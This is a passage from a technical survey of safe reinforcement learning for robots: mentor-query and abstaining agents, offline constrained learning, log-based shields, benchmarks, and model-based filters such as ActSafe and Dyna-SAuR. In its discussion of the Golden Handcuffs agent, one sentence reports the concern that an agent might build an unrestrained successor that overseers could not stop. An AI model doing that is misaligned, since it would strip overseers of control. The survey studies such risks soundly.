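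If the assumptions hold, the agent never takes an unsafe action, and the number of labels grows more slowly than the number of episodes. But the assumptions include a policy known to always be safe, such as standing still, and labels that are always correct. If the safe distance also depends on the load and no candidate rule accounts for it, the agent may rule out a cutoff it needs. Because the labels are yes-or-no, the person must also decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fall counts as safe.

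Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that can ask a *mentor* for help at any moment. The mentor shows what it would do in the current state, and the agent does the same. The agent never sees how dangerous its actions are. The goal is for the agent to ask less and less often while keeping its total probability of a catastrophe (harm that cannot be undone) only slightly above the mentor's.

The paper first proves that this is impossible in general. Even if the mentor is perfectly safe, an agent in the worst case must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. A solution requires two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The second, which the paper calls *local generalization*, is that the mentor's choices carry over to similar states. Copying what the mentor did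 in a state at distance d adds at most L · d to the danger, for some constant L.

The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. It acts on the prediction only if it has seen the mentor choose that action in a state within distance ε of the current one. Otherwise it asks the mentor. A wrong prediction then adds at most L · ε to the danger, so R wrong predictions add at most L · ε · R. A smaller ε makes each mistake less dangerous, but the agent has to ask more questions.

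The follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues gives rates for this trade-off. If n numbers describe each state and the agent acts for T steps, the added danger shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)) and the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, an agent acting for a million steps with n = 2 asks 100,000 questions, and the added danger is 0.1. With n = 10, it asks about 530,000 questions, and the added danger is 0.53. Halving the added danger takes 64 times as many steps for n = 2 and about four million times as many for n = 10. A robot with a camera has thousands of numbers per state, so the guarantee would help only if a few of them captured everything relevant to safety.

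The follow-up also extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, without resets and with infinitely many states. The same algorithm eventually earns nearly as much per step as the mentor while asking for help on a share of steps that approaches zero. The theorem guarantees performance only relative to the mentor's, so the agent can copy the mentor's faults. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues note that an earlier method by Kosoy (2019) can outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But that method requires finitely many states and possible environments.

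Similar inputs can carry very different risks on either side of a sharp threshold. If the risk of cancer rises abruptly for spots larger than 3 millimeters on an X-ray, a 3.1-millimeter spot is a bad match for a 3-millimeter one, even though the images are nearly the same. The agent's measure of distance needs to reflect this difference in risk. The agent also has to ask for help early enough, because a mentor can't do much for a robot that is already sliding.

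PAINT, a more practical method from *When to Ask for Help* (2022), learns to recognize irreversible states and requests an intervention when it enters one. This works for a robot that is stuck, but the request comes too late for one that has fallen. PAINT also needs thousands of labels marking which states are reversible.

### Declining to act

Liaw and Plaut consider an agent that has nobody to ask. They give it an existing policy that works well in familiar situations, and it can either follow that policy or abstain. Abstaining yields no reward and does no harm, but the agent doesn't learn what would have happened if it had followed the policy.

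Their algorithm always abstains when a situation is more than a certain distance from the familiar ones. Within that distance, it divides the possible situations into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the data show that doing so is harmful. The method is safe only if the reward changes gradually, falling by at most L for each unit of distance, so that acting in a situation close to a familiar one can't be disastrous.

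The agent may still do harm within the radius. For T decisions the radius is the natural logarithm of T, or about 14 for a million decisions, so a single mistake can cause a loss of up to about 14L. Longer runs permit larger mistakes because the radius grows with T. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, since a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the destruction of a robot, which no later decisions can make up for.

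It also assumes that doing nothing is always safe. This may be true for a robot standing on a platform, but stopping can be the most dangerous choice for a car in fast traffic or a drone in flight.

### Making unfamiliar situations unattractive

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, combine a mentor with an agent that has a reason to avoid anything new. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it expects them to continue as long as nothing changes. Trying something unprecedented could improve its rewards only slightly but might bring −L.

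A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value drops to −1 or below. With L = 999, this happens if the agent assigns at least a 0.2% chance to the reward dropping to −999 and staying there, because its expected value is then at most 0.998 − 0.002 × 999 = −1, even if everything else goes perfectly. Mentors also take over at random for a while, so the agent can learn from their actions.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on nearly all steps. They also show that when the agent acts on its own, it never causes a given kind of event before a mentor has, provided L is at least 2^(K + C). K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize the event, and C is a constant that they do not calculate. The designer doesn't have to list the events, but this safety guarantee covers only those simple enough for the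 chosen L.

This condition requires L to be at least 10³⁰ for a program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen characters of text, even if C is zero. A program that recognizes a fall from camera images would be far longer. Parts of the bound on the agent's performance grow with the square of L or faster, so an L large enough to cover such events makes the bound useless for any realistic running time.

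The share of time under a mentor's control goes to zero, but slowly. After a million steps, with the theorem's settings and γ = 0.99, the agent hands over control at random about once in every 100 of its own steps. Each handover lasts about 230 steps, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. After a billion steps, they are still in control about a quarter of the time.

The agent as defined also can't be computed exactly, because its belief covers every environment that a program could generate. An approximation might work in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it would be safe. Even the ideal agent's safety depends on mentors who never cause the event in question, including when they take over in the middle of a situation they did not create. The agent also can't tell good surprises from bad ones, so in the world where the ramp is solid, it may never use the ramp unless a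 mentor does first. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who regained control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

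## Learning from recorded data without further interaction

Learning from a log adds no new harm. A warehouse with 10,000 recorded trips could safely train a policy with a new reward or a tighter safety limit every night, as long as it didn't deploy the policy.

A learner that has only a log can't check its guesses. If it overrates an action, it may keep that mistake until deployment, whereas an online learner would eventually try the action and see what happens. A careful operator's log also contains little information about accidents, because a driver who always brakes in time never records what happens when nobody brakes.

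### Coverage

A log *covers* a policy if it contains enough examples of what the policy would do. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) uses a standard measure of this. For each state and action, the paper divides the share of the policy's steps spent there by the share of logged steps spent there. The largest of these ratios is the coverage coefficient. It is 1 if the log matches the policy perfectly and infinite if the policy ever does something the log doesn't contain.

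Suppose the two-lane robot's log holds a million steps, and the driver went fast in the middle lane M on 2,000 of them, or 0.2%. The linear program's policy goes fast there on about 3% of its steps, so the ratio is 15 if we ignore when in the trip those steps occur. If the driver had never gone fast in M, the ratio would be infinite, and more trips by the same driver wouldn't help.

Poor coverage also makes danger hard to estimate. By a standard inequality, the true probability of an outcome lies within

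√( log(2/δ) / (2N) )

of its observed share in N tries, except with probability δ. The two-lane robot has seven possible transitions. To be 90% confident about all of them at once, the learner sets δ to 0.1/7. If the driver took 1,000 slow steps in the ledge lane L and fell 10 times, the estimated risk is 1%, give or take 5 percentage points. If the driver took 20 fast steps there and fell twice, it is 10%, give or take 35 points.

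### A shield built from a log

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* turns such intervals into a shield, in four steps:

1. Put an interval around each transition probability.
2. For each state and action, compute the highest danger that any model within the intervals allows, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.
3. Remove the actions whose worst-case danger exceeds a limit.
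4. Improve on the driver's policy using the remaining actions. The learner first divides the probability of any removed action equally among the permitted ones. It then shifts probability toward the action with the best estimated reward, but leaves the probabilities of rarely logged actions as they are.

For the two-lane robot, the second step gives these results:

| State and action | Times logged | Falls logged | Worst-case danger | True danger |
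|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, slow | 996,980 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M, fast | 2,000 | 0 | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| L, slow | 1,000 | 10 | 6.0% | 1% |
| L, fast | 20 | 2 | 48% | 10.9% |

With a limit of 20%, the shield blocks going fast in L, although the action's true danger is only 10.9%. If the other counts stayed the same, the log would need about 1,000 fast steps in L, and so about 100 falls, before the shield allowed it. With a limit of 5%, no action in L passes, and the method uses the one closest to the limit.

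The method depends on the designer's list of possible transitions, especially where the log contains little data. If the driver had taken 20 fast steps in L without falling, the worst-case risk of a fall would still be about 35%, because the designer listed a fall as possible. If the designer had left falls off the list, the worst-case risk would be zero no matter how little data there was.

If the intervals contain the true probabilities and the agent acts safely afterwards, every permitted action meets the limit. As with the per-action shields computed from a known model, small risks can still add up over a trip. The stated confidence level also may not hold, because the inequality applies to observed frequencies, while the method centers its intervals on estimates that include a prior assumption about the probabilities. This assumption can shift the estimates noticeably when data are scarce.

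The experiments used four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs for each setting. With small datasets, shielded methods did better than unshielded ones. At every dataset size on a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the average return of the worst 1% of shielded runs was higher than the average return of all unshielded runs. On a slippery grid with holes, small datasets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

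These results are weaker evidence about safety than about reward. The paper infers safety from the average reward, since only unsafe states have negative rewards. A negative average proves that a policy sometimes enters an unsafe state, but a policy with a positive average may do so too. The logs were also unlike a careful operator's, because the policy that produced them mixed a sensible rule with random actions in equal parts on three tasks and was 95% random on the fourth.

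### How many logged samples are enough

For a finite table of states and actions, Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, prove a bound that contains the coverage coefficient. Their algorithm finds a policy that meets all m safety limits, and whose reward is within about ε of the best, from on the order of

min(S · A, S + m) · C* / ((1 − γ)⁴ · ε² · φ²)

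logged transitions, without logarithms. C* is the coverage coefficient of the best permitted policy, and φ is the Slater constant as a share of the largest possible total cost. In this notation, the strict simulator bound is S · A / ((1 − γ)³ · ε² · φ²). It has no coverage term because a learner with a simulator chooses what to sample.

The S + m comes from linear programming. Some optimal policy uses at most S + m state-action pairs, so with one constraint it needs a random choice in at most one state. The log has to cover only those pairs. On a grid of 25 states with 4 actions and one constraint, S + m is 26 while S · A is 100. Ignoring the additional factor of 1/(1 − γ), learning from a log with C* = 1 therefore takes about a quarter as many samples as learning with the simulator, and with C* = 50 it takes 13 times as many.

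Chen, Zhang and Wen also prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor C* in the worst case. Their hard example has many actions, each slightly better or slightly worse than doing nothing, and constraints that limit how often the agent may use any one of them. The best policy uses all the better actions, so the learner has to determine separately whether each action is good or bad, using only the samples of that action in the log. A second theorem shows that without some room under the limit, no method can guarantee zero violation from a finite log.

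C* is unknown because it depends on the best policy, which is also unknown. An adaptive version of the algorithm starts with a guess for C* and doubles it until the resulting policy passes a safety check and its reward stops improving. With high probability, the algorithm stops before the guess exceeds 4C*. The theorem doesn't apply if C* is infinite.

*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that an operator who doesn't already know the environment may be unable to plan a log that covers everything in a practical number of episodes. Even with no safety limit and the best logging policy that could be chosen in advance, a learner may need on the order of A^min(S − 1, H) / ε² episodes. In the corridor from the online section, for example, the operator could do no better than log random actions, which almost never reach the far end. On the 25-state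 grid, going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the bound for logged data by about a million, while the online bound S · A · H³ / ε² grows eightfold.

Later work extends the results to problems too large for a table. The usual method of adjusting λ is difficult to use here because it requires the safety cost of every policy it evaluates along the way, and the log may cover the best policy but not these intermediate ones. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore assumes that the log covers all policies. For linear models, *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) needs only partial coverage and on the order of 1/ε² samples, where an earlier method needed 1/ε⁴.

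Ko and colleagues allow more general models and require the data to cover only one optimal policy. With n samples, their error scales as C*/√n, so doubling C* quadruples the number of samples needed, compared with doubling it in the 2022 bound. The policy may also exceed the safety limit by this error. The learner's family of functions must still be able to represent the values of every policy the learner might consider, not just the one the data cover.

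### The 2023 benchmark

Most experiments with logged data use the DSRL benchmark, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It contains more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks in robot control and driving. To produce them, the team trained agents online under various safety limits and thinned out near-duplicates, so the logs contain many violations. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode does not exceed the limit.

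Simple imitation of safe trajectories did surprisingly well. Across the 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks in the main results, imitating all the recorded trajectories gave an average cost of 2.30 times the limit, while imitating only those within the limit gave 0.60 times. Reward fell from 0.34 to 0.27 on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest in the data. Methods that estimated future costs were inconsistent. One of them, CPQ, averaged 3.15 times the limit on these tasks, but had almost no cost and almost no reward on the driving tasks. Liu, Guo and colleagues attribute this to errors in the cost estimates, which make the policy unsafe when they are too low and so cautious that it hardly moves when they are too high.

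Later methods score better, though the comparisons are loose because papers use different tasks, limits and data. Ko and colleagues' method kept the average cost within the limit on all eight tasks from one of the simulators, but its average reward was 0.30, against 0.52 for copying safe trajectories, and was almost zero on two tasks with a four-legged robot. *DexDICE* (2026), which learns from ten high-reward and ten safe example trajectories as well as the full log, met the limit on 31 of 38 tasks in a re-curated version of the benchmark.

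*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) points out that the benchmark's test limits only average cost. A policy that passes can therefore still have dangerous episodes.

### Generating the accidents a log lacks

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses learning from logs with few or no accidents. Suppose a person stops a robot just before each collision. The last recorded state is safe, but without the intervention, the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. A learner that treats every logged state as safe will learn to drive toward obstacles at full speed.

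Their method, PROCO, fills in the missing collisions:

1. Train several models on the log to predict the next state.
2. Have a language model write a program that marks unsafe states, based on a description of the task and the safety rule. The program should err on the side of caution and also mark states close to unsafe ones.
3. Check the program against the log and, if available, up to 100 unsafe transitions. If it misses any of these, or marks too many or too few of the logged states, ask the language model to revise it.
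4. Start from logged states, simulate short futures with the learned models and keep those that end badly.
5. Learn from the log and these futures which states lead to harm, then train a policy that avoids them.

The cautious marking in the second step matters because prediction errors accumulate. If the program marks a strip beside the ledge as unsafe, the learned model has to predict the robot's path only as far as the strip, which takes fewer time steps than predicting it all the way to a fall.

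Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks after removing all but 100 unsafe transitions per task, which they kept for checking the program. FISOR, an existing method, met the cost limit on none of the tasks by itself and on 15 with PROCO. Its average cost fell from 10.70 times the limit to 0.60 times. But its average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14, and was close to zero on several tasks, so much of the safety came from doing little. The limit also allowed an average of up to 10 unsafe steps per episode, although the stated goal was no violations.

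Removing any one of the learned models, the cautious marking or the checks made the policies less safe. Simulating further ahead reduced safety on navigation tasks, where the models were less accurate. When Xue and colleagues put all the unsafe data back, PROCO still reduced cost but also lowered the reward FISOR earned.

The main theorem assumes that the true next state is always among those the models predict. This is hard to verify near a ledge that nobody approached, because all the models learned from the same log and can make the same mistake there. A weaker version allows for prediction error, but its guarantee gets worse as the error grows.

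### Certifying the data

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) consider logs without a recorded safety cost for each step. They use two simpler kinds of judgment: which of two short clips looks safer, and whether a whole episode exceeded its safety budget.

The clip comparisons train a model that scores states, and each trajectory gets the average score of its states. To choose a cutoff, the method draws 200 random trajectories and obtains a label for whether each exceeded the budget. Starting with the top 15% of scores, it tests whether at most a quarter of the selected trajectories are unsafe, then loosens the cutoff until a test fails. If about 30 of the 200 labeled trajectories are in the top 15%, the first test passes only if at most four of them are unsafe. If the first test fails, the method issues no certificate and returns a cautious selection instead. In either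 case, the policy learns by imitating the selected trajectories.

The method selects whole trajectories because avoiding harm often takes a sequence of actions, such as braking and then turning. Haroon and Fleming also tried giving more weight to individual steps that looked safe. Even when they used the true costs, this led to average costs of 235 and 169 on two tasks with a budget of 20.

The policies stayed within budget on 12 of 15 tasks from the 2023 benchmark. Imitating the truly safe trajectories did so on the same number, but requires a label for every trajectory. Three older methods that use a cost for every step stayed within budget on five, four and two tasks. But the method issued a certificate on only four tasks. The clip comparisons and labels came from the benchmark's own costs, so the experiments didn't test the method with human judgments.

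The chance of issuing a wrong certificate is at most 10% per run, but more than 10% of the certificates issued can be wrong. On one task, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, and every one of them was wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend estimating and reporting how often the method would certify a given dataset.

More importantly, the certificate covers the training data, not the policy trained on it. On a swimming-robot task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, yet the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even when every selected trajectory was safe, imitation exceeded the budget on three of 20 tasks. The certified data can still help other methods. One older method exceeded the budget on navigation tasks when it learned from the full log, but was safe in all 36 runs after retraining on certified selections from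 the four tasks.

### States outside the log

A policy learned from safe data can still be unsafe because small errors can lead to situations the data doesn't cover. If the policy departs from the driver's choice on 1% of steps, it will depart at least once on 63% of 100-step trips. A departure may put the robot on a square the driver never visited, where the policy has nothing to imitate and further errors are more likely.

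A shield built from the log doesn't solve this. In a state with no data, the interval for each listed transition's probability runs from almost zero to one. If every action there could lead to a fall, they all look about equally dangerous, and the fallback has no good basis for choosing among them.

The benchmark scores include what happens when a policy strays from the recorded data, because researchers run the finished policy in the simulator and count the violations. Someone who has only a log can't do this. If the driver never crossed a loose board on a platform, the log would be the same as if the board were secure. Fine-tuning the policy on the real robot could reveal the loose board, but only by exposing the robot to it.

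## Experiments in simulated tasks

Researchers often test safe online learning in simulated tasks, where they can measure how much harm a method would do in the real world without causing any. They record the steps the agent takes, the reward it earns and the failures it causes during training, and average these over several runs. Most agents use neural networks, because a table can't list every possible state when each state is described by, say, 17 continuous numbers.

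The failure count depends heavily on when counting begins. Some studies don't count failures during an initial period, but a real robot would suffer those failures too.

### The threat method on a circuit and in a crowd

Maeda and colleagues instead treat the simulator as a tool the designer actually has, so accidents inside it do no harm. They mainly ask how safe the trained policy is.

In Maeda and colleagues' Circuit task, a vehicle has to complete a lap without hitting the wall. It earns about 1,250 points per lap and loses 200 for a collision. In the Jam task, the agent has to leave a room while eight objects move at random. They compared the threat method with model predictive control, which simulates the next few steps before every move and picks the most rewarding action that looks safe. They also tested deep Q-learning with a penalty for danger. In deep Q-learning, a neural network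 learns the long-term reward of each action.

The table gives the average reward and the share of episodes with a crash. Model predictive control used a horizon of four steps on the circuit and three in the room. The Q-learning column uses the lowest penalty weight listed for each task.

| Setting | Threat method | Model predictive control | Penalized Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit, training layout | 1,439; 0% | 1,055; 35% | 1,432; 5% |
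| Circuit, narrowed | 377; 0% | 959; 55% | −151; 100% |
| Circular track | 130; 0% | 351; 0% | −189; 100% |
| Room with 3 objects | 78.2; 0% | 77.5; 5% | 77.2; 4% |
| Room with 8 objects (training) | 69.1; 0% | 65.3; 20% | 47.1; 38% |
| Room with 15 objects | 33.0; 2% | 36.6; 45% | 16.5; 66% |
| Computing time per circuit episode | 1.0 s | 36.5 s | 0.9 s |
| Computing time per room episode | 1.2 s | 285 s | 0.4 s |

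The threat method was the safest in every setting, though model predictive control matched it on the circular track. The threat method was also fast enough for a real vehicle. In the room, it took about 12 milliseconds per move, while model predictive control took nearly three seconds.

The threat method stayed safe on new layouts because it treats a wall as a row of fixed points and adds up their threats, so when a wall moves, only the points' positions change. The Q-learning agent had learned to drive between the original walls and crashed on almost every trip elsewhere. The threat method's driving skill carried over less well than its safety. It scored 377 points on the narrowed circuit, and on the circular track model predictive control scored more than twice as many points as it did, with neither method crashing.

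In a third task, collecting apples among bombs, penalized Q-learning earned more reward than the threat method but hit a bomb in about 80% of episodes.

These results don't test the theorem behind the limit b/H. The theorem requires the danger up to the end of the episode, but the threat estimates covered only the next five steps of episodes that lasted 100 or 200. The crash rates also don't rule out small risks, since even 100 episodes without a crash would be compatible with a true rate of 3%. The method also needs a fast simulator, because the threat estimates took five billion simulated steps in total, which the computing times in the table don't include.

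### Learning danger from accidents

An agent with no simulator and no model has to learn about danger from its own accidents, and it can forget what it learned. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes how this happens in deep Q-learning. Once the policy becomes safe, accidents become rare in the training data. The network then loses what it learned from them, and the policy can gradually start causing accidents again.

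Their remedy, called intrinsic fear, trains a second network to estimate the probability of a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. After each catastrophe, the method labels the last few states as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe, and trains the second network on equal numbers of both. It then subtracts a multiple of the estimated danger from the agent's reward estimate. The designer only has to supply a detector that recognizes a catastrophe after it happens. Unlike the threat method, intrinsic fear has no fixed baseline policy and doesn't forbid any action.

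On Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, plain deep Q-learning typically caused 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With intrinsic fear, some early runs lasted for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes. In the unsuccessful runs, the danger estimate rose only in the last five moves before the pole fell, too late to correct. Lipton and colleagues then widened the window to 20 steps. On the Atari game Seaquest, however, intrinsic fear earned much more reward than plain deep Q-learning but had about the same rate of catastrophes.

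Early accidents can also make an agent too cautious. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross an island without stepping into the water. After some early penalties, it rated nearly every square as bad and moved back and forth between a few squares near the start.

Their method trains a network to predict how many steps remain until the next unsafe state. The prediction is a set of probabilities over distances of up to 40 or 80 steps, learned from the agent's recent experience. The policy receives these probabilities as extra inputs, so it can distinguish a risky square from a harmless one. The method can be added to existing safe learning algorithms and needs no prior knowledge of the environment.

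Mani and colleagues added the predictions to four algorithms, including constrained policy optimization (CPO), which improves a policy in small steps while keeping its estimated cost under a limit. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, CPO dropped the pen 6,667 times during training without the predictions and 4,797 times with them. Across the four algorithms, drops fell by 20% to 31%, and reward rose for all four. In a driving task, CPO's total collision cost fell from 2,715 to 1,997, and its success rate rose from 9% to 47%. On two navigation tasks, the cost per step fell by only 2% to 7%. Two other algorithms, tested on the navigation tasks for two million steps each, also learned faster with the predictions.

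The hand still dropped the pen thousands of times. A tighter safety limit reduces the number of drops, but when Mani and colleagues lowered CPO's limit to one drop per 100 episodes, the hand stopped moving. They therefore allowed one drop per ten episodes in their main pen experiments.

### Trying actions in a learned model

An agent can avoid some accidents by learning a transition model, usually called a *dynamics model* in this literature, from its data and trying actions in the model first. The model's predictions are reliable only where the agent has enough data.

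Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, start from the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. At some point the car hasn't hit anyone yet but can no longer stop. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that it always leads to a failure within H* steps. If a failure costs C on every later step, the best policy avoids irrecoverable states as long as

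C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed about 0.11 for a horizon of 10 steps, 1.7 for 100 steps and 23,000 for 1,000 steps. The penalty therefore stays manageable only if danger becomes visible soon before a failure.

Thomas and colleagues' theorem covers environments without randomness. It assumes that the model gives a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that the agent plans for the worst of them. In the experiments, an agent used several learned models to simulate ten steps ahead on four robots: a hopper, a cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The cheetah failed if its head touched the ground, and the others failed if they fell over. The agent knew which states were unsafe but had no safe starting policy, and its first data came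 from random actions. It earned similar or better rewards than safe methods without a model, with a fraction of their failures. But planning for the worst case made the agent explore too little, so Thomas and colleagues averaged over the models' predictions instead, which means the theorem doesn't cover the agent they tested.

CRABS, which Luo and Ma introduced in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), aims for no failures during training. It starts with a policy that is safe but earns little reward, then learns a model together with a *barrier certificate*, a function that marks out a region the agent can stay inside, and gradually enlarges that region. CRABS had no failures on simple tasks with two to four numbers per state, where earlier methods had hundreds of failures before reaching decent rewards.

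As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, also start from policies known to be safe. Their agent learns a model with error bars and treats a policy as safe only if it meets the cost limit under every plausible version of the model. Learning then has two stages:

1. Among the safe policies, choose the one that leads to the states where the model is least certain. The new data narrow the error bars, so more policies qualify as safe.
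2. After a fixed number of episodes, seek reward among the policies that qualify.

The first stage matters because the best policy may lie outside the starting set, and an agent that seeks only reward may never collect the data needed to show that policy is safe.

For ActSafe, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Their tests with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that provides error bars, came closest to the theorem's setting. On a pendulum and a cart-pole, ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration.

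A second version uses neural networks and camera images. As and colleagues tested it for five million steps in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. It exceeded the safety limit far less than three other methods, though one of them earned slightly more reward. Safety didn't count during the first 200,000 steps. The limit was also loose, at 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode, so an agent could incur 120,000 units over the remaining 4,800 episodes without breaking it.

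### Two orders of magnitude fewer failures

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, report the largest reduction in failures. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, needs no safe starting policy, only a definition of failure and some initial data. It repeats three steps:

1. Train seven networks to predict the next state. Where they agree closely, count the model as reliable.
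2. Inside the model, train a safety filter that keeps the agent away from both failures and unreliable regions. The filter divides the possible actions in each state into allowed and forbidden ones, and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one.
3. Train the policy behind this filter, partly in the model and partly in the environment. The new data enlarge the reliable region, so the next filter can be less strict.

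In one test task, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a point near the end of its track. In the other, a two-legged walker had to move forward without leaning or jumping too far. The walker's state has 17 dimensions and its action has six. Averaged over ten runs, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other methods on both tasks. On the cart task, it never failed more than once per run. Its reward was the highest of the safe methods on the cart task and about equal to the best of them on the walker task.

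These counts exclude the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without any safety constraint: 30,000 steps for the cart and four million for the walker. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so the walker's data would fill at least 8,000 episodes. If the walker fell in 1% of them, it would have fallen at least 80 times before counting began. The comparison is still fair because every method received the same data or the same number of uncounted steps, but the hundredfold reduction applies only to harm after the initial period. An operator who already has suitable logs could use those instead and avoid new harm at this stage.

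The table compares each method with an alternative from the same study. The counts can't be compared across rows because the tasks and definitions of failure differ.

| Study | Task | Starting knowledge or data | Failures with the method | Failures with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton and colleagues | Cart-Pole | Catastrophe detector | A few hundred in successful runs | 4,000–5,000 |
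| Mani and colleagues | Robot hand with pen | None | 4,797 | 6,667 |
| CRABS | Simple control tasks | Safe policy with low reward | 0 | Hundreds |
| As and colleagues | Pendulum and cart-pole | Safe starting policies, assumed by the theorem | 0 | More than 0 |
| Eisele and colleagues | Cart with distant goal | 30,000 unconstrained steps | At most 1 per run | At least 100 times as many |
| Eisele and colleagues | Two-legged walker | 4,000,000 unconstrained steps | At most 1% of the alternative | At least 100 times as many |

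### Whether the model itself reduces harm

A learned model reduces the number of real steps an agent needs because the agent can practice inside it, but several comparisons suggest that a model alone doesn't make the agent safe. When Thomas and colleagues removed the penalty for failure from their method, it learned about as quickly but failed more often. Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with a method that used the same kind of model and the same initial data but no filter. That method earned the most reward of all those tested, but it had at least 100 times as many failures as Dyna-SAuR. ActSafe incurred safety costs during exploration after As and colleagues removed its allowance for model errors.

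So most of the reduction in harm comes from avoiding predicted failures and places where the predictions are unreliable. With the model, an agent can do this before the first accident of a given kind, which methods that learn danger only from accidents can't avoid. But the agent gives up some reward, and the cautious version of ActSafe finished with less than the incautious one.

All of these methods also depend on how many steps ahead they predict. The threat estimates of Maeda and colleagues covered five steps, the simulated futures of Thomas and colleagues ten, and the predictions of Mani and colleagues at most 80. Dyna-SAuR's filter covers about 100 steps on average. These horizons suit falling poles and robots, which fail soon after they lose control, but not a robot that enters a long one-way corridor with a drop at the end. Mani and colleagues acknowledge that their method would rate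 the entrance to such a corridor as safe.

The theorem for ActSafe also assumes smooth dynamics, meaning that a small change in state or action changes the outcome only slightly. This isn't true at a ledge, and the walker's motion also changes abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground. Dyna-SAuR handled the walker's abrupt changes, but it used over 100 times as much initial data as for the cart, mainly because the walker's actions have six dimensions instead of one. Its reward on the walker then stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues say that enlarging the reliable region is difficult when states have many dimensions.

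Safe starting knowledge can be a policy, as in CRABS and the theorem for ActSafe, or data. As and colleagues suggest obtaining the policy from a simulator or from demonstrations, and SOOPER obtains its policy from a simulator. Without such starting knowledge, as in the experiments of Mani and colleagues, the agent has to cause failures to learn what they are.

### Fewer samples than the bounds, and fewer guarantees

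If each of the 17 numbers that describe the walker's state had only ten possible values, there would be 10¹⁷ states. The sample bounds for finite tables grow at least in proportion to the number of states, so they would require more than 10¹⁷ samples. Eisele and colleagues used four million initial steps and then 40,000 per round of training. ActSafe has a similar gap between its bound and the training it actually used. The bound on the number of episodes grows with T⁶/ε², where T is the episode length and ε the permitted error. For T = 1,000 and ε = 10, this is 10¹⁶ episodes before multiplying by the remaining factors. The image-based version trained for about 5,000 episodes.

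The experiments are consistent with the bounds. A tabular bound has to hold even in environments where every state behaves differently, whereas neural networks rely on similar states behaving alike, which they mostly do in these tasks. The agents also concentrate on the states that matter for the task, as in the small grids of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, and they didn't have to come within ε of the best possible policy.

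In exchange, the deep methods lose most of the guarantees. Dyna-SAuR and the image-based version of ActSafe both estimate uncertainty from disagreement between networks. Eisele and colleagues checked this on the cart task by comparing predictions with true outcomes on two grids of states. Wherever the method classified the model as reliable, the error in the next state was below 0.01. This is good evidence for that task, but it doesn't prove that the estimates are reliable on others, because networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong.

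When a problem is solved exactly, raising the penalty for danger never makes the optimal policy more dangerous, but with deep learning a higher penalty can produce a more dangerous policy. In the Circuit task, Maeda and colleagues found that adding a penalty weight of 200 raised the Q-learning agent's crash rate from 5% to 40% and lowered its reward. The agent did worse on both measures because the penalty made the problem harder to learn.

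## Experiments on physical robots and the cost of an inaccurate simulator

A policy that stays within its safety limit in a simulator may exceed that limit on a real floor, because small simulator errors add up over a trip. More simulated samples don't reduce these errors.

### How simulator error becomes hidden danger

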